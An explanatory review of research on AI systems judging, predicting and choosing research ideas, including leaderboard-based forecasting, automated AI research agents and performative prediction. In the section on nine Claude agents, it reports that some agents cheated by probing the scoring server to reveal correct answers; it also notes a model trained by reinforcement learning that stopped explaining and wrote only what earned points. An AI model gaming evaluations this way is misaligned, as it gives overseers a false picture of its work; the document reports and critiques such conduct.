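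The reward models were then used to train small idea generators. The students preferred their own generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older model, in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 comparisons. Results this close to half could easily be luck. Personal taste may also have mattered less than ordinary quality control. In tests judged by GPT-5.6 Terra, the full system beat a version without the personal reward model 67% of the time. It beat a version without the checks 91% of the time, where the checks looked for faults such as invented results or impractical plans.

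Rating 2,000 ideas is a lot of work, and few researchers would do it. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, needed only 15 comparisons from each of seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Their system first scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including novelty, generality and importance. These scores are the same for everyone, but each researcher has different weights:

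preference for A over B = Σ weight × (A's score − B's score) + adjustments

The sum runs over the six criteria, and the adjustments are rules for particular kinds of proposal. In this invented example, two researchers accept the same scores but make opposite choices:

| | A's score minus B's | Researcher 1's weight | Researcher 2's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Generality | −1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
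| Preference for A over B | | 1.5 (chooses A) | −0.4 (chooses B) |

The "hindsight" in the title refers to how the system learns to score proposals. During training, a teacher model receives information about what happened after each proposal, including the finished paper's results and citations. It uses this information to correct the scoring instructions, but leaves the outcomes themselves out of them. For example, the system kept giving top marks for novelty to new arrangements of known methods, so the teacher revised the instructions to reserve those marks for fundamentally new ideas. When the system scores a new proposal, it uses only information that was available at the time.

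The system starts every researcher with the same weights, then adjusts them to fit that researcher's 15 choices. The starting weights come from the preferences of three language models that saw the later evidence. This "population" taste therefore partly reflects popularity, and no panel of scientists checked it.

On ten new comparisons per researcher, the system scored 0.693, compared with 0.642 for the best rival method. A prediction counts as correct only if it stays the same when the two options are swapped, and choices the researcher was sure about get more weight. But the starting version, which had no personal data, already scored 0.680. Personalising it added only 0.013, about one extra correct answer out of 70.

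Personalisation had larger effects on individual researchers than on the average. Two of the researchers judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five of them. For each of those five, a model shared by both researchers must be wrong about one of them. The personalised system predicted both choices correctly in three of the five. Its correct predictions rose from four to eight out of ten for one researcher, but fell from seven to six for the other.

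In a separate trial, 20 researchers from several fields used the personalised system to explore proposals. Fan and colleagues compared it with a language model that had the same record of each person's earlier choices. When the two recommended different proposals and the researcher showed more interest in one, they favoured the system's choice 68% of the time. Signs of interest ranged from opening a proposal to adopting it. Personalisation is useful for helping people find projects they want to work on, but a system that learns someone's taste will also learn their blind spots.

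Preserving different tastes can help a field even when the average expert has better judgement than most individuals. Suppose there are two independent ways to attack a problem, the first with a 40% chance of working and the second with a 30% chance, and any competent team can find out whether an approach works. If two teams both follow the average expert, they will choose the first approach and have a 40% chance of solving the problem. If one team has unusual taste and tries the second approach, the chance that at least one team succeeds rises to 58%.

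## Predicting which research idea will work

Two teams need to know roughly how likely each approach is to work before they can sensibly divide their effort between approaches. Outcome prediction tries to estimate this. Unlike a citation forecast, the estimate can be checked against the experiment's result.

Most work on predicting research outcomes so far concerns AI research, where an experiment is a computer program and many results are public scores on standard tests, called benchmarks.

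### Learning from leaderboards

Papers with Code, a website that has since closed, ranked published methods by their benchmark scores. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used these rankings to train small language models to predict which of two ideas would score higher.

They started with 1,918 leaderboards for language tasks. For each entry, a language model read the paper that introduced the method and described the idea without its name, date or results. The descriptions came with a statement of what the benchmark measures, because the same idea can do well on one benchmark and badly on another.

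Mule and colleagues then rescaled the scores on each leaderboard from 0 for the worst entry to 1 for the best. They paired ideas from the same leaderboard and roughly the same period if their scores were about one, two or three standard deviations apart. If the standard deviation was 0.2, ideas scoring 0.7 and 0.5 would be paired, but ideas scoring 0.7 and 0.65 would not. This gave 10,619 pairs for training and 869 for testing, with no idea in both sets.

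They trained the models in two ways. The direct method teaches a model to name only the winner. The other method first trains the model to imitate 170 explanations taken from papers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model gains 3 points for a correct answer, loses 3 for a wrong one, and gains up to 1 more for using the right format. When they skipped the imitation step, the model eventually stopped explaining its answers and wrote only the few words needed to earn the points.

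| | Language benchmarks | Other fields, 2024 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before training | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B trained to name the winner | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B trained to reason first | 71.4% | 48.4% |

As with Scientific Judge, a model had to pick the right idea in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. Before training, Qwen3-8B picked the same idea in both orders for 29% of the language pairs, and it was correct on about 69% of those. Much of its improvement therefore came from learning to ignore the order of the ideas. On the pairs that each model answered consistently, the directly trained model was right 82% of the time and GPT-5 was right 69% of the time.

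### Does the model recognise good ideas or new ones?

Newer methods tend to score higher on leaderboards, so a model could do well by inferring an idea's age from its technical content. In the language test, the newer idea won 55% of the pairs, the older one won 21%, and the rest paired ideas from the same year. A rule that always chose the newer idea, and chose arbitrarily but consistently when the years matched, would score about 67%, which is higher than GPT-5's score.

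The directly trained model got 85% of pairs right when the newer idea won and 70% when the older one did. It must have learned more than a preference for newer ideas, because that preference alone would have given the wrong answer every time the older idea won. Mule and colleagues consider the model's remaining preference for newer ideas a reasonable lesson about scientific progress. But that preference doesn't help someone choose between two ideas proposed this week. The model's 65% accuracy on pairs from the same year is probably a better guide to how useful it would be for that choice.

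Other checks for superficial cues gave mixed results. Rewording the winning idea made no significant difference to any model. The directly trained model also did not significantly favor longer descriptions, but the model trained to reason was right 77% of the time when the winning idea had the longer description and 65% when it had the shorter one.

The models may also have seen some of the results in their original training data. Mule and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the scores, partly because models not trained on this task score so badly. Their low scores are weak evidence, since the training could teach a model to use results it had already memorized. The training pairs also came from the same leaderboards and years as the test pairs, so the model could learn which kinds of method were doing best on a benchmark at the time, which a real forecaster wouldn't know yet.

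The advantage over GPT-5 almost disappeared on the 705 pairs from other fields. Some of the drop is to be expected, because these pairs included close contests and subjects the models had not trained on. On the 52 pairs in which every paper dated from 2025 or later, the model trained to reason got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25, but 52 pairs are too few to show much.

### Experts against a trained model

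In an earlier study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) separated past from future more strictly. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and tested it on 1,585 more, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge ended in June 2024. Both ideas in a pair were compared in the same paper, which makes it more likely that they were tested under similar conditions. Each comparison used at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on most of them.

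Training and a tool for searching older papers raised accuracy from 51.9% to 77%. Wen and colleagues also required the right answer with the two ideas shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%, although they describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing. A model would score about 50% if it consistently preferred one idea in each pair for reasons unrelated to which was better.

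Mule and colleagues later tested their models on Wen's pairs without further training, and the best one scored 67.5%. This is better evidence than the results on their own leaderboards that such training carries over to new ideas.

Wen and colleagues also had 25 language-processing researchers judge 45 of the pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right for 29 (64.4%). Choosing the most accurate researcher on each topic after the fact gives 60%. Seven pairs is too small a difference to measure the system's advantage precisely, but the experts clearly found the task hard. Ideas with impressive mathematics often misled them.

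The system was less susceptible to misleading cues, though not immune to them. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas had little effect on its accuracy. A language model then generated 289 other shortcuts that the system might be using, such as favouring specialised methods. On average, the system's accuracy was 81.3% when a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% when it pointed to the wrong one.

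Published papers are a biased sample, since researchers are less likely to write up a method that failed. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas, some by people and some by AI, each paired with the existing method it was meant to beat. The system got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the ideas succeeded. If two-thirds failed, always predicting failure would score 67%.

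### What newer models can do without special training

General models have improved since then. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models the code for a small machine-learning task, its current score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. They had asked for half of the 288 changes to be plausible ideas that would make the score worse, so a model couldn't do well just by predicting improvements.

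Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, was right 69% of the time. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49). If predictions and results follow bell curves, the idea Opus 5.5 ranks first should on average have 70% (√0.49) of the best idea's advantage over an average idea.

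All five models underestimated large changes, and some of their errors were big. GPT-6 Astra proposed a stronger complexity penalty in a program that identifies dog breeds, expecting it to hurt performance. Opus 5.5 agreed and predicted a large drop in the score, but the score rose by one standard deviation. The conditions were also easy for forecasting, since the models could read the exact code and each experiment ran for at most 15 minutes.

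### How ideas fared when researchers tried them

Experts may do badly at these tests partly because many of an idea's weaknesses are hard to see on paper. In Si and colleagues' experiment, where reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, researchers each chose a topic and were given a random idea on it to carry out, without knowing who or what had written it. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, and only one dropped out because the idea was too vague. Afterwards 58 reviewers read the projects' code and short papers.

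| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The human ideas scored higher at the end, but the difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once, so the experiment doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

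Practical compromises explain a little of the fall. Six of the 24 AI ideas called for people to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One proposal had excited a reviewer because it included consulting native speakers of several languages. The researchers didn't consult them, and a later reviewer complained that it was hard to tell whether the method worked. But when Si and colleagues left out those six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

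The main reason seems to be that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Reviewers who saw the results noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that hardly improved on a simple alternative. For the AI ideas, reviewers' excitement before and after the results was moderately negatively correlated.

All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the AI-generated ones came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Newer models may write better proposals, but readers would still have to judge them without experimental results.

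### Filtering 100 ideas

Even an unreliable predictor can save a lot of work. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, of which 10 would work, and a predictor selects 70% of the good ideas and 30% of the bad ones. The laboratory then tests 34 ideas (7 good and 27 bad) instead of 100, and misses 3 good ones.

These rates correspond to a pairwise accuracy of about 77% when one idea is good and the other bad, if the predictor's scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width. The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives:

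| Pairwise accuracy | Good ideas approved | Bad ideas approved | Experiments saved | Good ideas lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 50 | 5 |
| 64% | 6 of 10 | 36 of 90 | 58 | 4 |
| 77% | 7 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 66 | 3 |
| 88% | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 74 | 2 |

At 77%, the filter saves 22 experiments for every good idea it loses. A laboratory that can run all 100 experiments should do so if a good idea is worth more to it than 22 experiments. If it can run only 34, the filter finds 7 good ideas, compared with an average of 3.4 when choosing at random.

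Rejecting some good ideas matters less when new ones are easy to produce. With a budget of 100 experiments, the laboratory could have an AI system generate roughly 294 ideas of the same quality and test the 100 that the filter approves. It would find about 21 good ideas instead of 10. This assumes that the predictor is as accurate on the laboratory's own ideas as it was on published ones, and the results on newer papers suggest that it may not be.

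In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used a language model to choose which programs an AI agent would run on 20 machine-learning tasks. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, the language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. The agent took about 15 hours to reach the average score that it reached in 24 hours without this selection.

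A small trial can be more useful than further thought about a proposal. Letting the filter run small pilot experiments before choosing improved the final score, although progress was slower at first. Running every candidate in full and keeping the best would have raised the score from 0.684 to 0.748, not counting the extra computing time. The filter that only read the candidates achieved about 40% of that gain, and the one that also ran pilots achieved about 70%.

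A model that can pick the better of two options won't necessarily pick the best from a longer list. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model which picked the better of two programs 61% of the time picked the best one from a longer list only 31% of the time.

### Learning from experiments

When experiments take few enough resources, a system can test its ideas and learn from the results. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns written ideas into code and tests them. Its two fixed goals were to improve a small model's mathematics and to train another small model faster.

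They first used evolutionary search, in which a language model is given the results of earlier ideas, combines the successful ones and tries new ones. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. It cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

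They then used reinforcement learning, with each idea's result as the reward. The average result improved, but the best did not. On the training-speed task, many ideas were versions of two simple changes. One replaced a standard way of rescaling numbers inside the network with another, and the other averaged saved copies of the model. These versions made up 51 of the first 128 ideas and 119 of 128 by the end. Both changes were easy to code, whereas complicated ideas often failed to run and so received no reward.

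An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose a safe idea always scores 50, while ambitious ideas score 65 one time in five and otherwise score 0. The ambitious ideas average only 13, so a predictor trained on average scores would favour the safe one. But a researcher who tried ten different ambitious ideas would have an 89% chance of at least one 65. When only the best result matters, a predictor should estimate how high an idea could score as well as its average score.

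### What a correct prediction leaves open

An idea that will work may still not be worth pursuing. The safest predictions are often about small changes, like the two that came to dominate in the reinforcement-learning experiment. Other ideas may already have been tried. Si and colleagues noticed that several of their system's proposals closely resembled papers from the previous three months. Such a proposal may well succeed, but because similar work already exists, pursuing it would add almost nothing unless the field needs a replication.

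A failed experiment can be very useful, like the RECOVERY trial's negative result on hydroxychloroquine. Failures can also improve later predictions. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the records of earlier AI experiments, including those that had made things worse. Across five research settings, the average correlation between its ranking of new experiments and the true ranking rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting they compared 13 models, and the weakest model with the records did slightly better than the strongest model without them.

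A laboratory that runs only the ideas its predictor approves never finds out which rejected ideas were good, so the predictor can't learn from those mistakes. Running a few randomly chosen rejected ideas would use up some experiments now but show what the predictor is missing. Wang and colleagues leave open how to balance immediate improvement against learning for later decisions.

Another limitation is that leaderboards exist only for problems that somebody has already chosen to measure. Popular problems are also overrepresented in the training data, because a leaderboard with 4 methods supplies at most 6 pairs, while one with 40 supplies up to 780. About a fifth of Mule and colleagues' pairs come from question answering alone. A neglected problem with no benchmark supplies no pairs, and a model trained on other problems can't be used to judge whether the neglected one deserves attention.

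## Choosing experiments inside an AI company

An AI company has more ideas for improving its models than it has the computing power to test. As AI systems take over the coding and run more of the experiments, people spend more of their effort deciding which experiments to run. How well AI systems learn to make those decisions will affect how fast AI improves.

### Why taste matters when computing power is scarce

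*AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives a well-known version of this argument. A fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an AI system that codes better than any human, yet its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding was just one of several bottlenecks. Experiments still need computing power, and people still have to help choose them. Research taste is hard to train because feedback on a choice is slow and there are few examples to learn from. A later system in the scenario is better than any human at research as a whole, including choosing experiments, and makes about a year's worth of progress every week.

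An invented project shows why faster coding isn't enough. Suppose the project takes 100 days, half of them spent waiting for experiments to run:

| | Coding and analysis | Running experiments | Choosing what to do | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 45 | 50 | 5 | 100 | – |
| Coding and analysis 50 times faster | 0.9 | 50 | 5 | 55.9 | 1.8 times |
| Better choices also halve the number of experiments | 0.5 | 25 | 5 | 30.5 | 3.3 times |

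Even if coding were instant, 55 days of work would remain. The company could then go much faster only by buying more computing power or by learning more from each experiment, which taste helps it do.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that AI can greatly speed up research without good taste. Paradigm-shifting ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. In one test, Anthropic fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance, then asked its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make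 it 4 times faster.

Anthropic adds that if people mostly set directions while Claude does the rest, each person can direct much more work. It also suggests that taste may be a skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes, though it accepts that current training methods may not teach them this.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI must match the best researchers' taste before it can speed up research. But incremental research also requires choosing what to scale up and which of several fixes to try first, and a wrong guess wastes computing power. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with AI, have produced far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so choosing well may be becoming more valuable.

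### Can a model choose a better next step?

Anthropic tested part of this judgement on its own researchers' work. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude Code, its coding agent, on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments, one in each session, when the researcher took a detour that sent the work off course before it eventually recovered.

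Various Claude models saw only the work from before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

| Model | Judged better than the researcher's choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 64% |

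Each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the differences between neighbouring models could be due to chance, but the rise from 51% to 64% probably isn't.

Anthropic had picked moments when its researchers chose badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview chose better than they did in general. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose a good step 70% of the time, independently of each other, and the judge picks at random when their steps are equally good. The model would win 85% of comparisons when the researcher chose badly and 35% when the researcher chose well, which makes half of all comparisons overall. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and uses the researchers' choices only as a fixed standard for comparing models over time.

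To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This rules out a judge that nearly always sides with other Claudes, but a milder bias is still possible.

A model that wins 64% of the time against bad human choices and 20% against good ones would win half of all comparisons only if about 68% of the researchers' choices were bad. Experienced researchers presumably do better than that, so they were probably still ahead of the models. This estimate is rough, because many ordinary decisions fall between the two sets and some of the models' losses on the strong moves may have been ties.

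Another weakness is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge had access to the eventual solution, so it could recognise similar suggestions, but it had no such evidence about whether a new approach would work.

The test also covers only the next step in a problem somebody has already chosen. Claude seems to be developing taste in next steps first, as Nanda expects people to. Anthropic reports that Claude still has large gaps in its ability to choose goals, which is consistent with the models' weak results on whole research proposals in TASTE.

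### Nine agents on one research problem

If experiments take few enough resources, trying many ideas may partly make up for choosing them badly. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an AI safety problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum.

The problem was how a weak model can train a stronger one, which resembles the problem people would face in supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The task for both models was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The weak model labelled the training examples, with some mistakes, and the strong model had to learn from those labels. The score was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovered:

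gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on the correct answers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the best possible score is 80%, and the strong model reaches 75%, then the method has recovered 75% of the gap between 60% and 80%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in another five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model costs.

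The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers were tuning published methods while the agents could invent their own. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, which let them adapt their methods to the test. Some cheated, for example by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of the cheating methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company detected and disqualified the entries produced by cheating.

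Results on other tasks are a better guide to what the agents had discovered. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code, which was still double the human baseline. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened performance in coding.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had recovered 78% of the gap, while another had recovered 93%. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the agents' best work. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the larger model to evaluate each reply was too simple. They also warn that the agents tend to exploit features of the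 particular models and data they use to develop their ideas.

### Was it taste or the number of attempts?

People made some of the most important choices before the agents started. They chose a problem with a single automatic score, which most safety problems lack, and designed the scoring. They also gave each agent a different starting direction, such as using tools to examine a network's internals or reweighting the training examples. With these directions, the agents recovered more than four times as much of the gap as the human baseline. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much.

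The directions were vague, though, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. The agents also succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. The researchers therefore question whether such work needs taste or just a variety of ideas. Anthropic likewise suggests that agents might "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with very good taste would have reached.

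How well that works depends on the cost of each experiment. Suppose 1 in 100 untested ideas works, but 1 in 20 works when a researcher with good taste picks them. Finding one that works then takes an average of 100 attempts without taste and 20 with it. The 80 extra attempts cost $4,000 at $50 each, which a company would hardly notice, but $80 million at $1 million each. In the April project, each training run used a small model and took less than two hours. A company testing a change to its largest models can afford far fewer attempts.

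A company can run small, cheap tests first and pay for large experiments only on the ideas that pass. The agents did this without being told. They did much worse in early trials when they were given a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, because many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice. Much of what looks like good taste may come from testing early and dropping bad ideas quickly. But a small test can mislead, as the Sonnet 4 result shows, so someone still has to judge which small results are likely to hold at full size.

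### How much research AI now leads

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's September 2026 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measures of AI's share of research and development, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

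This rise is very fast, but it doesn't measure taste, because Claude can lead work that a person chose, as the agents did in April. Anthropic's models also supplied the ratings behind the 26%, so the figure depends on what they count as leading. A more direct measure would record who proposed each large experiment, who approved it and whether it was worth the computing power.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

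The best outside evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing researchers. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

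According to Globaia, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. This supports Anthropic's argument that research can speed up a lot while people still choose the directions. It doesn't show how much more would come from choosing better directions.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that this pace is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and sees no clear bottleneck that would stop it from increasing. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether the choice of experiments is one of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's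 reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

### Where a popularity forecast could help

An AI company's staff and agents can't try every new method that other researchers publish. The company could use a popularity forecast to pick out the methods that many people are likely to adopt, then test the most promising ones on its own models.

The company could also use a forecast to predict which results others will publish soon. If university groups are about to compare ten ways of cleaning training data, the company may do better to wait for their results and use its computing power on something else. The forecast would give a rough estimate of λ, the rate at which others finish a project, although having many groups work on a question doesn't guarantee a quick answer.

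### What the citation record leaves out

A forecast trained on publications can't learn from work that companies keep secret, so a rival may already have solved a problem that looks neglected in the literature. This may not matter much to the company choosing experiments, because it can't use a result it has never seen. A second solution adds less for society, although it may still be useful if the rival never releases its own.

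Most failures are also missing from the literature. If ten laboratories try an idea and only one succeeds and publishes, the literature contains one success and no failures, although the true success rate was 10%. Wen and colleagues point out that AI agents record every failed attempt automatically. A company could train an outcome predictor on these records, and it would be a better guide to the company's next experiment than citations. Such records have already helped language models rank new AI experiments more accurately.

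Much of what a company needs to know also interests few people outside it. Wen and colleagues note that a new method may have to run efficiently on the company's chips and fit its existing software. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested the settings one at a time and traced the fault to an obscure debugging option in about two hours, rather than the usual two to three days. Choosing those tests well was very valuable to Anthropic but would probably earn no citations.

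Choosing experiments by their predicted citations can also undervalue safety research. A test that reveals a flaw in how a company monitors its agents may prevent serious harm, but the company may have good reason not to publish it. Some safety papers get many citations, especially when their methods also make models more useful. A citation forecast will tend to rank those papers above equally important work that only reduces a risk.

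Companies also have to decide how much computing power to give safety research. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Citation counts offer little help in judging whether 6% is enough. A model that predicts total citations would give higher scores to papers in larger fields. Scientific Judge compares papers only within a subfield, so it has not learned to compare a safety experiment with one that would make a model more capable.

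## When following forecasts narrows research

One company that uses a popularity forecast privately has little effect on what everyone else studies. But if many laboratories and funders follow the same forecast, they can make it come true.

### How a forecast can cause what it predicts

Suppose researchers can choose between topics A and B, and 55% of papers are about A. A forecaster predicts that A will stay ahead and recommends it. If half of researchers follow the recommendation and the rest choose as before, A's share becomes

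0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 55% = 77.5%

The forecaster was right about A's popularity, but A is no more valuable than before. If the forecaster had recommended B, B's share would have risen from 45% to 72.5%, and a forecast that B would lead would also have come true.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for predictions that influence what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* that this influence can make a prediction more or less likely to come true. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, it sends drivers there and makes the road busier.

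Research forecasts can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. A forecast that a topic will gain citations tends to come true because it attracts researchers, who will cite the existing papers on the topic. But if many laboratories read that a problem will stay neglected and start work on it, that forecast may prove wrong. Similarly, a model designed to steer researchers away from crowded topics could crowd the topics it recommends if everyone used it.

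Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning, where a forecaster becomes more accurate by predicting current behaviour better, and steering, where the forecaster does so by changing behaviour to make it easier to predict. In the example, someone who always guesses that the next paper will be about A is right 55% of the time before the recommendation and 77.5% afterwards, and all of that improvement comes from steering.

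When people act on a forecast, its accuracy does little to justify it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however strongly predictions affect events, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under a new name. Goodhart's law describes measures that become less reliable once people target them, whereas a popularity forecast can become more accurate as people follow it.

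The effect can also grow if the forecaster retrains on the new papers. Suppose the researchers who ignore the advice split between topics in the same proportions as last year's papers. A's share would then rise from 77.5% to 88.8% in the second year and 94.4% in the third. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model "performatively stable" if it still looks like the best model on the data its own use produced. They compare this to an echo chamber, because there is no reason in the data to change the model even when a better one exists.

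Real researchers have grants, equipment and training that make switching topics harder than this. But citations already create a milder feedback loop without any software. In Singer's *Predicting discoveries* (2017), the network scientist Roberta Sinatra says that visibility, luck and a positive response help highly cited researchers keep gathering citations. She warns that basing predictions mainly on past success may kill novelty.

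### AI tools and the range of topics

The best-known evidence that AI narrows research is about AI tools in general rather than popularity forecasts. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

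To find papers that used AI, Hao and colleagues trained a language model on titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. They then asked 12 experts to check 1,320 papers, with three experts judging each one. The experts agreed closely, and the model's F1 score against their labels was 0.875. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the period studied predates chatbots, and common methods included programs that classify images.

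Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders, defined as the last author on a paper, 1.37 years sooner.

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a program that turns each paper into a point, with similar papers close together. They took random batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to the furthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in over 70% of more than 200 subfields. This measure depends on the single most unusual paper in each batch, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, based on how evenly papers were spread across topics.

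The abstract says that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%", a stronger claim than the comparison supports. AI papers can be more alike than other papers without narrowing science as a whole. Science narrows only if the people who wrote them would otherwise have studied more varied topics, which the comparison can't show.

Hao and colleagues accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. The career advantages remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but ambitious or well-funded scientists may still be more likely to take up AI. The concentration of topics seems to come largely from the availability of data. AI use was almost unrelated to how popular a topic already was, how well its earlier papers had done or how much priority funders gave it.

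So the study gives little reason to think that these scientists were following the crowd, but it suggests how a citation forecast could add to the concentration. AI papers received almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, so a forecaster trained on this record might learn to recommend projects that use AI, which are most common where data are plentiful.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), another observational study, analyzed 227 million works and reached a similar conclusion about topics. It separated papers that used AI as a method from papers that only discussed it. The papers that used AI covered fewer topics and received more citations, but journals also retracted them more often in most fields.

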